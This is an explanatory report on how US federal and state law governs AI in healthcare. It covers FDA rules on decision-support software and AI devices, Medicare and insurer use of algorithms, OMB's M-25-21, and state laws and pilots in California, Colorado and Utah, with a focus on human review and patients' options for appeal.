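1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
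2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance whose current version dates from 29 January 2026. It recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by telling doctors what the software is for, what information it uses, how the developers built and tested it, and whether anything is missing from the patient's data.

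Two of the guidance's examples involve breast screening. One program uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status (whether she carries a gene variant that raises her risk) to suggest that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms. It is not a device, provided the doctor can see the reasoning. The other program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the woman's medical record and the radiologist's written report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It is a device because doctors can't check its advice. They can't tell which information it uses, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or what drove the recommendation.

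A maker can therefore avoid regulation partly by explaining its software well. That makes some sense, since a doctor who understands the advice is better able to reject it. But the fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the doctor to be able to do, and doesn't require her to do it. The program does not become a device if she accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation, so her patients may get neither the FDA's checks nor a human review.

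The US health secretary can bring exempt software back under device law, after public notice and comment, if they find it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Software that analyses images or signals

A mammography program analyses a medical image, so it fails the first criterion no matter how well it explains its results or how carefully the radiologist checks them. Software that analyses CT scans, pathology slides or photographs of skin fails for the same reason.

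For signals, the FDA distinguishes single results from repeated measurements. Exempt software may use one blood glucose result, which is medical information, but software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because the stream is a "pattern".

The contents of a radiologist's report also count as medical information. Suppose mammography software gives a tumour a low score, the radiologist agrees and reports the mammogram as normal, and a second program uses her report to suggest routine screening. The second program could be exempt even though its advice depends on the first program's mistake. The patient would then have two programs to ask about, but only the maker of the mammography software would have to report incidents to the FDA.

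### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. The main differences from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* of 2022 are these:

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the other criteria are met |
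| Risk scores | Fail criterion 3 | Blanket statement removed; no enforcement against some longer-term risk scores |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Discussed mainly under criterion 4; stroke and sepsis alerts are still devices |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under criterion 3, as a reason for concern about single answers | Discussed under criterion 4, without the warning about single answers |
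| Explanation for the doctor | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |
| Tools for patients | Devices, subject to the FDA's other policies | No change |

The change on single recommendations matters most to patients. The FDA applies *enforcement discretion* to this software, which means the software is legally a device but the agency does not intend to apply the device rules to it. For example, a program could summarise a radiologist's findings and add one specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to review and finalise. If that recommendation harmed a patient, the maker might not have tested the program to the FDA's standards and might not report the incident.

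The limits of the policy are vague. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The policy covers a program that predicts future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar information, but not one that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), notes that the cut-off between the two is unclear.

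The FDA's treatment of automation bias is harder to defend. In 2022 the agency warned that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. In the new guidance it still recognises automation bias, particularly in urgent cases, but it removed that warning just as it relaxed its policy on single answers. The agency may have changed its mind about the risk, but it gives no evidence for doing so.

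Supporters of the revision say that the old guidance went beyond the statute. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the old guidance included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, who argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions and held back useful software. The statute's wording gives them some support, because it refers to "recommendations" and does not require software to offer a list. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the changes to the administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation.

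Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, and they welcome the lighter disclosure rules for companies with proprietary methods. But they criticise the agency for making such large changes without public comment, and ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They argue that risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated the software.

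#### Tools that patients use themselves

Software that advises patients or caregivers directly cannot use the exemption, because the third criterion requires a health professional. The guidance refers readers to other FDA policies for the details, and under some of them the agency chooses not to enforce the rules against low-risk apps. One of the policies it lists covers the clinical evaluation of software, but the FDA had already withdrawn its own guidance of that name on 7 January, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

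General-purpose chatbots are a bigger gap. Many people ask them about symptoms, but MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were outside the FDA's purview. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone, no clinician has reviewed the answer, and probably no device maker has a duty to report the error.

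### How AI devices reach the market

Like Canada and the UK, the United States classifies devices by risk, from Class I (lowest) to Class III. Makers of AI devices normally use one of three routes:

- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as a *predicate*.
- **De Novo classification.** This is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. Once the FDA accepts it, later products can use it as their predicate.
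- **Premarket approval.** This is the strictest route, mainly for Class III devices, and usually requires clinical trials.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, most of them through 510(k) clearance. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on the devices authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The other devices may still be accurate, since makers often test them on stored images. But patients can't assume that FDA-cleared software has been shown to improve patients' health.

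#### The clinician's role

The *intended use*, which the maker proposes and the FDA reviews, determines what the software may do and what it leaves to the clinician. For diagnostic imaging there are three main roles:

| Role | What the software does | What the clinician does | If the software misses something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts staff to urgent scans or moves them up the queue | Reads every scan as usual | The scan waits its normal turn |
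| Second reader or reading aid | Marks suspicious areas or scores the scan | Reads the whole scan and decides | The clinician may still catch it |
| Autonomous | Issues the result | Acts on the result without interpreting the image | The patient may hear nothing until the next test |

Second-reader software, in the strict sense, shows its marks only after the radiologist has read the scan, but many newer products show them during the reading. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, September 2026) reported the clearance of software that finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Other software flags patients for further checks. The FDA has put programs that flag possible heart conditions in Class II, according to *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026).

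The intended use restricts the company, which cannot advertise triage software as a replacement for a radiologist. But the Act generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device as they see fit. A radiologist who barely looks at a scan before accepting the software's score may be negligent, but she has not broken device law.

The Mammography Quality Standards Act, which the FDA also administers, adds a safeguard by requiring a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. A US clinic therefore could not let software alone issue the result in the missed-cancer case. The Act does not guarantee that the physician will read the mammogram carefully.

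#### Testing with users, labels and updates

In *human-factors testing*, a maker watches typical users work with a device and looks for mistakes that could cause harm. Makers of imaging software may also run reader studies, in which radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. Both kinds of test can reveal confusing screens or excessive trust in the software. But they usually take place before sale, with users who know they are being watched, so they can't show how carefully a tired radiologist will check the software's output two years later.

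The FDA proposed more detailed advice for AI devices in January 2025. The 67-page draft covers the user interface, data and risk throughout a product's life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It also recommends labels that explain how a device uses AI, how well it performs and where it is likely to fail. A radiologist could use such a label to answer a patient's questions, but the draft does not require her to show it to the patient.

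The draft was still not final on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The year before, the draft had been on the FDA's second-tier list, along with guidance on what human-factors information makers should submit.

The rules on updates are further along. The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society [RAPS], 2024) and reissued it in August 2025. Makers can use these plans, which approve planned updates in advance, with all three routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A mammography company might use a plan to retrain its software on images from new scanners. It almost certainly could not use one to remove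 the radiologist, because autonomous reading would be a new intended use.

### Autonomous diagnosis since 2018

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system it had allowed on the market. The software checks photographs of a patient's retinas for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, without needing a clinician to interpret the images. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

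The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, led a trial of 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Of the 819 whose results the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild disease. The software identified 173 of them (87.4%) and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%) and referred 65 unnecessarily. About 4% of people with a negative result therefore had more than mild disease. The trial deliberately recruited extra people at high risk, so that figure would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic.

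The FDA authorised the test through the De Novo route for adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. People who had symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, or who had already had certain eye treatments, were supposed to see a specialist instead. Clinics had to use a specified camera, and the maker had to train operators to take usable photographs.

These conditions reduce errors but do little for a patient who gets a wrong result. One of the 25 missed patients would have been told to come back in a year, with no human reading as a backup. He could ask for a referral, but the FDA's conditions did not entitle him to one. Unlike many patients, he could at least easily find out that software had made the diagnosis.

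The best-known successors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, do the same job. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and later cleared a version of AEYE-DS for a handheld camera. Retinal screening suits autonomous software unusually well because the software looks for one disease and a positive result sends the patient to a specialist. A mammogram or chest X-ray can show many more conditions, and any that the software doesn't look for can harm the patient.

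#### Generative AI

The FDA is now considering how to handle devices that use generative AI, whose outputs are much harder to test in advance. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and changes no policy.

The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, describes a scale from general information, through action under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. Software for patients may count as riskier because they can't check its output. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not lower the risk. Judging risk this way would be a better test of human review than checking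 for a disclaimer, because it depends on what the software leads people to do.

The paper also raises the possibility that the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, for example by having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs. These reviews could show that a product was getting worse, but they would miss most patients' results. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative tools are devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

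Industry broadly favors the risk scale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports it but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products. The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. But Innolitics says that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a narrow, clinician-supervised language-model function, in December 2025. Both may be right. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the department may not count it as generative.

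### Incident reports, recalls and mammography complaints

Manufacturers must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would likely do so if they happened again. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public.

Hospitals and outpatient diagnostic centres have 10 working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer alone. The US rule covers independent imaging centres, which Canada's hospital reporting rule does not, but it exempts doctors' offices.

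The reporting rules cover harm from poor design, inadequate labels and user error. A cancer that grew because a radiologist trusted a low score could therefore be reportable even if the software worked as designed. But as in Canada, the hospital first has to suspect the software.

A patient can send her own report through MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary reporting programme. Like a Yellow Card in the UK, the report may help the agency notice a pattern, but it won't lead to a review of her diagnosis.

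Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, though the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. A software recall often means updating the product rather than withdrawing it. Patients whose scans were processed by the faulty version would most need hospitals to review those scans, but a recall doesn't automatically lead hospitals to do so.

The mammography law goes further by requiring every facility to have a system for resolving complaints and to tell patients how to take an unresolved serious complaint to the body that accredits it. Facilities must also release a patient's images and reports on request. If the FDA believes poor quality at a facility may have put patients at serious risk, it can require a review of the facility's mammograms and have the facility notify those patients. This review is the closest thing in FDA law to a second reading,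 but the FDA decides when to require one, and a single missed tumour would rarely be enough to trigger it.

### Appeals for manufacturers

A company that disagrees with a significant FDA decision about its device, such as a refusal of 510(k) clearance, has 30 days to ask a more senior official to review the decision. The agency generally has to decide within 45 days of the request, or within 30 days of a meeting if the company asks for one. The company can then challenge some decisions in court.

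Patients have no equivalent way to challenge a diagnosis. Anyone can file a *citizen petition* asking the FDA to take a particular action, such as requiring a warning that software performs poorly on dense breasts. The agency must respond within 180 days, but it can reply that it needs more time. A patient can't sue a company simply for breaking the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, because the government is almost entirely responsible for enforcing it. She needs a claim under other law, such as negligence.

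### Should a product regulator hear patients' appeals?

The FDA has good reasons not to review individual diagnoses. It doesn't have the patient's records or examine her, and states, not the FDA, license doctors. Some lawyers already question the agency's authority over software that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA would also have a conflict of interest, because a ruling that software had caused a misdiagnosis could cast doubt on its decision to clear the product.

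Handling appeals would give the FDA a lot of work on top of reviewing new devices. US facilities perform roughly 40 million mammograms a year. If cancers were found after a clear result as often as in the Johns Hopkins study, there would be almost 30,000 such cases annually. Johns Hopkins isn't typical of the whole country, and most patients wouldn't appeal, but even a small fraction would be a lot of cases.

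The FDA could make recourse easier without deciding any cases itself. It could ask makers to build software that stores each patient's original score and the software version that produced it. For an autonomous test, it could require the result to include instructions for getting a human reading. It could also expect makers to count how often clinicians later overturn the software's results, much as the ICO asks of organisations in the UK.

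These measures would be modest extensions of what the agency already does. It approves the clinician's role in using a device, and Congress has already given it duties towards patients through the mammography law. Some of the measures might need new legislation, particularly if they bound clinics as well as manufacturers. The measures would not help patients harmed by exempt decision-support software, because its makers do not have to apply to the FDA.

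## United States: rules for insurers, hospitals, federal agencies and states

Patients in the United States have strong rights when an insurer refuses to pay for care but much weaker ones when a hospital gets a diagnosis wrong. If a Medicare insurer won't cover a woman's MRI scan, a health professional must have reviewed the refusal, and she can appeal through five levels, ending in federal court. If a radiologist and an AI program both miss her cancer, she has no comparable rights unless she is a patient of the veterans' health system.

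### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment or scan before the patient has it.

Two binding rules limit how insurers can use software for these decisions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued the first in April 2023, and it requires insurers to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The second requires a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise to review a request before the insurer refuses all or part of it as medically unnecessary. Software can therefore approve a scan by itself but can't lawfully refuse one as medically unnecessary without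 that review.

CMS explained how this applies to AI in a memo of 6 February 2024. At the time, several insurers were facing class actions for allegedly using AI to deny coverage, according to McDermott's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More*. Under the memo, insurers may use algorithms to assist with decisions. But according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), they may not rely on an algorithm that uses data about other people and ignores the patient's own records and her doctor's advice. For example, an insurer can use software to predict how long a patient will need in a nursing home, but can't stop paying on the predicted day without checking her condition.

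The memo only interprets the regulations, though Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* ties it directly to the binding 2023 rule. CMS proposed more specific rules on AI in late 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025. The existing rules specify who must review a refusal but not how long the review should take. A doctor who signs refusals in batches may well be breaking these rules, but a patient who sees only the refusal letter would not know.

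#### The five levels of appeal

| Level | Who decides | How the patient gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconsideration | The insurer, using a physician who did not make the first decision | Asks within 65 days of the date on the refusal |
| 2. Independent review | An outside organisation under contract to CMS | Automatic if the insurer upholds its refusal |
| 3. Hearing | An administrative law judge | Asks within 60 days, if at least about $200 is at stake |
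| 4. Medicare Appeals Council | Officials of the federal health department | Asks within 60 days |
| 5. Judicial review | A federal district court | Sues within 60 days, if about $2,000 or more is at stake |

For care she has not yet received, the first two levels of appeal normally take up to 30 days each, or 72 hours each if waiting could seriously harm her. The second level is free, independent and automatic. Most people with private insurance have a similar but shorter process. They can appeal to the insurer and then ask for an external review, which binds the insurer.

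A coverage appeal can sometimes help correct a diagnosis. Suppose a woman finds a lump after a clear mammogram, her doctor orders an MRI, and the insurer refuses because the mammogram was normal. An independent reviewer could overturn the refusal, and the MRI might then find the cancer. But the appeal would not change the original mammogram report or compensate her for the delay.

### The WISeR pilot

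Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. CMS is testing wider use of it in the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The pilot covers New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and is due to run from January 2026 to the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

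In CMS's WISeR pilot, technology companies use AI to assess whether care is medically necessary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025) reports that the pilot started with 17 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to overuse, waste or fraud, including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and some nerve-stimulator implants. The companies must employ qualified clinicians for medical reviews, and CMS says a licensed clinician, not the technology, recommends any refusal to pay.

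The companies earn a share of the money their reviews save, so they have a financial reason to refuse requests. CMS disagrees, arguing that the companies are rewarded for getting decisions right the first time. It will monitor denials and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the pilot (DLA Piper, 2026). These checks are useful, but they depend on CMS noticing when a company refuses too many requests.

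A doctor can resubmit a rejected request any number of times, but nobody can formally appeal the rejection. Traditional Medicare's five-level appeal process becomes available only after the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim, and Medicare has refused it. Few patients will want to risk having to pay for an operation in order to appeal.

WISeR may not last its full six years. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the CMS notice setting up the pilot was a rule that Congress could disapprove. HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026) reported in July that a disapproval resolution was on the Senate's calendar and that the pilot was still running.

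### What hospitals owe their patients

#### Discrimination by software

One federal rule covers diagnostic AI in hospitals, but it addresses only discrimination. Section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability when they use "patient care decision support tools". Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists diagnostic guidance tools and software that is a medical device among the tools covered.

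Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This duty works well for a kidney-function formula that includes the patient's race, but less well for mammography software, which may use only an image and still miss more cancers in Black women. The general ban would cover such software, but this duty might not.

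A patient can complain to the Office for Civil Rights in the federal health department, normally within 180 days. The office can make a hospital change its practices but doesn't reread scans. The nondiscrimination rule doesn't help her if the software is equally bad at finding cancer in everyone. The part of the federal code that contains the rule was still in place in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024).

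#### Information about predictive tools

Since January 2025, separate rules have required companies that make certified electronic health record systems to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supply with the system, including its purpose, its training data, and how well it performed in tests of accuracy and fairness. A doctor could use this information to explain to a patient why a sepsis alert might have failed, but the rules don't require hospital staff to share it with patients. The rules also don't cover tools that the record company doesn't supply, such as a mammography program the hospital bought from another company.

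In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider plan to deregulate health software. Without them, hospitals would have to negotiate for the same information in their contracts. Large hospitals could probably get it, but small ones have less bargaining power.

#### Complaints and records

As in Canada and the UK, ordinary complaint routes are more useful for challenging a wrong diagnosis than most AI rules. Hospitals that take Medicare patients must have a grievance process and reply in writing, stating the steps they took to investigate and the result.

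Within three years of receiving care, Medicare members can also complain to a *Quality Improvement Organization*, an independent body under contract to CMS. A doctor reviews the medical records and decides whether the care met professional standards. This is one of the few US routes in which an outside clinician must examine the quality of an individual's care, and it covers missed diagnoses. The organization can't change the diagnosis or award money.

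The federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), gives patients a right to copies of their records, normally within 30 days. A patient can ask for her images and any AI score the hospital used in her care. She can also ask for a correction, but the hospital can refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete. If it refuses, she can add a statement of disagreement.

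### Federal agencies and M-25-21

The closest US equivalent to Canada's Directive is a memorandum to federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The current version is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace its required practices to a decade of work by civil society groups, companies and academics, and to a similar memo from the Biden administration.

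M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and take feedback from users and the public. They had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

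The memo presumes that AI for "patient diagnosis, risk assessment, or treatment" is high-impact when it is a principal basis for the agency's decision. The same presumption covers the medical functions of devices and the allocation of care in public insurance, so it probably applies to WISeR too. This is a clear difference from Canada:

| Subject | M-25-21 | Canada's Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | Software that makes or helps with an administrative decision |
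| Diagnosis in a government clinic | Presumed high-impact | Probably not covered |
| Risk levels | High-impact or not | Four |
| Independent check | Someone in the agency who did not develop the system | Outside experts, from level II |
| Notice to the person | Only in some pilots | Before the decision, from level II |
| Explanation to the person | None required | After a refusal, from level II |
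| Human role before the decision | Oversight "suitable" for the use | A human final decision at levels III and IV |
| Review after the decision | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Information about existing routes |
| Exceptions | Waivers, and small pilots | No exemption for pilots that affect real clients |
| Rights a person can enforce | None | None directly |

M-25-21's written requirements on recourse are stronger than Canada's. Agencies must ensure that people affected by AI-enabled decisions have access to human review and a chance to appeal any negative effects, while the Canadian clause refers only to recourse that already exists. Agencies may adapt an existing appeal process, and should not put unnecessary burdens on the person using it.

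The Canadian Directive does more than M-25-21 to ensure people know there is something to appeal. The Biden memo required agencies to notify people adversely affected by certain kinds of AI, but M-25-21 dropped that requirement. A patient may therefore have a formal right to human review but never learn that AI was involved.

"When appropriate" and "principal basis" also give agencies a lot of discretion. OMB accepts that AI can contribute to a decision in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for it. A federal hospital could argue that its radiologists treat a mammography score as one piece of advice among several, and that none of the minimum practices therefore apply. That argument would be weaker if the radiologists almost never disagreed with the score.

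An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver unless the law or government policy prevents it. Pilot programs are exempt if they are small and short, the officer approves them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The memo states that it creates no rights for the public, so a patient could not sue an agency simply for ignoring it.

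#### The veterans' health system

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system, so M-25-21 affects more patients there than anywhere else. The VA's public inventory for 2024 listed more than 200 uses of AI. One well-known system, REACH VET, uses health records to identify veterans at high risk of suicide. Clinicians then review these veterans' care and contact them.

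The VA has an appeal process that predates M-25-21 and suits a wrong diagnosis unusually well. A patient who can't settle a disagreement about a clinical decision with her care team can take it to the hospital's patient advocate and start a *clinical appeal*, whether or not the clinician used AI. Senior clinicians at the hospital review the decision, and she can then appeal to the regional network, which may get an outside opinion. If a VA radiologist and a program had missed the woman's cancer, she could appeal to ask for a new reading, though the network that runs the hospital would make the final decision.

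She could also seek compensation by bringing a negligence claim against the government, as other patients of federal hospitals can. Under a separate law, a veteran disabled by VA care can receive disability payments if the VA was at fault or the harm was not reasonably foreseeable.

The VA's oversight of newer tools is less developed. In January 2026 its inspector general warned that the health system had no formal way to identify, track and resolve safety risks from the generative AI chat tools its clinicians were using. An appeal can correct one patient's record, but the VA needs a formal tracking system to notice that the same tool has misled several doctors.

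### State laws

Several states have gone further than the federal government on human review, and most of their laws also concern payment:

| Law | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) | A licensed physician or other competent professional must decide whether care is medically necessary | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| California's law on AI-written patient messages (AB 3030) | A notice that generative AI wrote the message, and instructions for reaching a human | In force since 1 January 2025 |
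| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice, and either an opt-out or a human appeal | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Notice, and human review after an adverse outcome | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; enforcement in doubt |
| Colorado's HB 26-1139 | A competent professional must review and approve medical-necessity denials that use AI | Start date of 1 January 2027, subject to any referendum |

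#### California

SB 1120 is similar to the Medicare Advantage rule but applies to insurers that California regulates. Their software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and it must take account of the individual's medical history.

AB 3030 comes closer to covering diagnosis. A hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write a message about a patient's clinical information must state in the message that AI generated it and explain how to contact a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. If generative AI wrote the mammogram letter and no licensed professional reviewed it, the law would require the clinic to tell the woman that AI had written the letter, but not that other software had scored her images.

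According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's new privacy rules require businesses that use automation for significant decisions, including those on healthcare services, to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But the rules apply only if the business uses the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement if they understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and can change the decision. The radiologist in the missed-cancer case would probably meet that test. California's privacy law also excludes most medical information that health privacy laws already protect, so even a fully automated diagnosis in an ordinary clinic may not be covered.

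#### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have let people appeal adverse decisions to a human, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which keeps a right to human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The new law defines human review unusually well. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, be trained for the task, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and "not default to the system output". For a mammogram, primary evidence would presumably mean the images, so a radiologist who looked only at the software's score would not meet the definition.

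Yet hardly any patient with a wrong diagnosis can use it. The law exempts medical devices overseen by the FDA and HIPAA-covered healthcare providers that operate from Colorado. Either exemption would exclude the missed mammogram. The letter also might not count as an adverse outcome, because it didn't deny her a service. The repealed law probably wouldn't have helped her either. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that that law exempted cases in which a provider implemented AI recommendations.

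Exempt hospitals in Colorado must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. They must give more detail if software helps decide who gets financial assistance, including how to ask for human review where it applies. Patients may therefore learn how to challenge a decision about financial assistance but not one about their medical care.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* allows insurers to use AI to speed up approvals but requires a competent professional to review and approve any denial based on medical necessity. The bill has a small drafting problem because it takes its definition of "artificial intelligence system" from a subsection that SB 26-189 has rewritten to define "automated decision-making technology". Courts would probably decide that the legislature intended the new definition to apply, but an insurer could dispute this.

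#### Will the state laws survive?

SB 26-189 is the law most immediately at risk. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 law, and the federal government joined the suit, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court stay on enforcement also covered SB 26-189 and would last until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

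The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the notice and review rights, has continued to write the detailed rules. The October draft kept the January start date, and the attorney general's office said it would focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve more months. The complaint about timing is fair, since the final rules were due only shortly before businesses had to comply.

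In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump criticised state AI laws as a patchwork and used Colorado as an example. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 also named the Colorado law, which had by then been repealed. But an executive order can't cancel a state statute, and Congress has not passed a general law that overrides state AI rules.

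Older federal laws already limit what states can do for patients. States generally can't apply their coverage rules to Medicare Advantage plans. They also can't regulate *self-funded* employer plans, in which the employer pays the medical bills itself. These plans cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. A Californian in a self-funded plan therefore has federal appeal rights but isn't protected by SB 1120.

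### Utah's prescribing pilots

California and Colorado require human review of insurers' refusals, while Utah is testing how much human review it can remove from medical care. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant regulator to relax a rule for a particular product for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first prescribing pilot lets Doctronic's software renew existing prescriptions for $4 each. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The software then prescribes on its own, and about 10% of its prescriptions go to a random safety review.

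In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board said the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep getting refills without an assessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen also warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

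Utah added three more pilots in October, for acne treatment, refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot is the most relevant to diagnosis because the software, from Nolla Health, starts a new treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor chose. Sunil (2026) reported in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the software can prescribe only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, and that the pilot will last a year.

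Physician review becomes lighter in three stages, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

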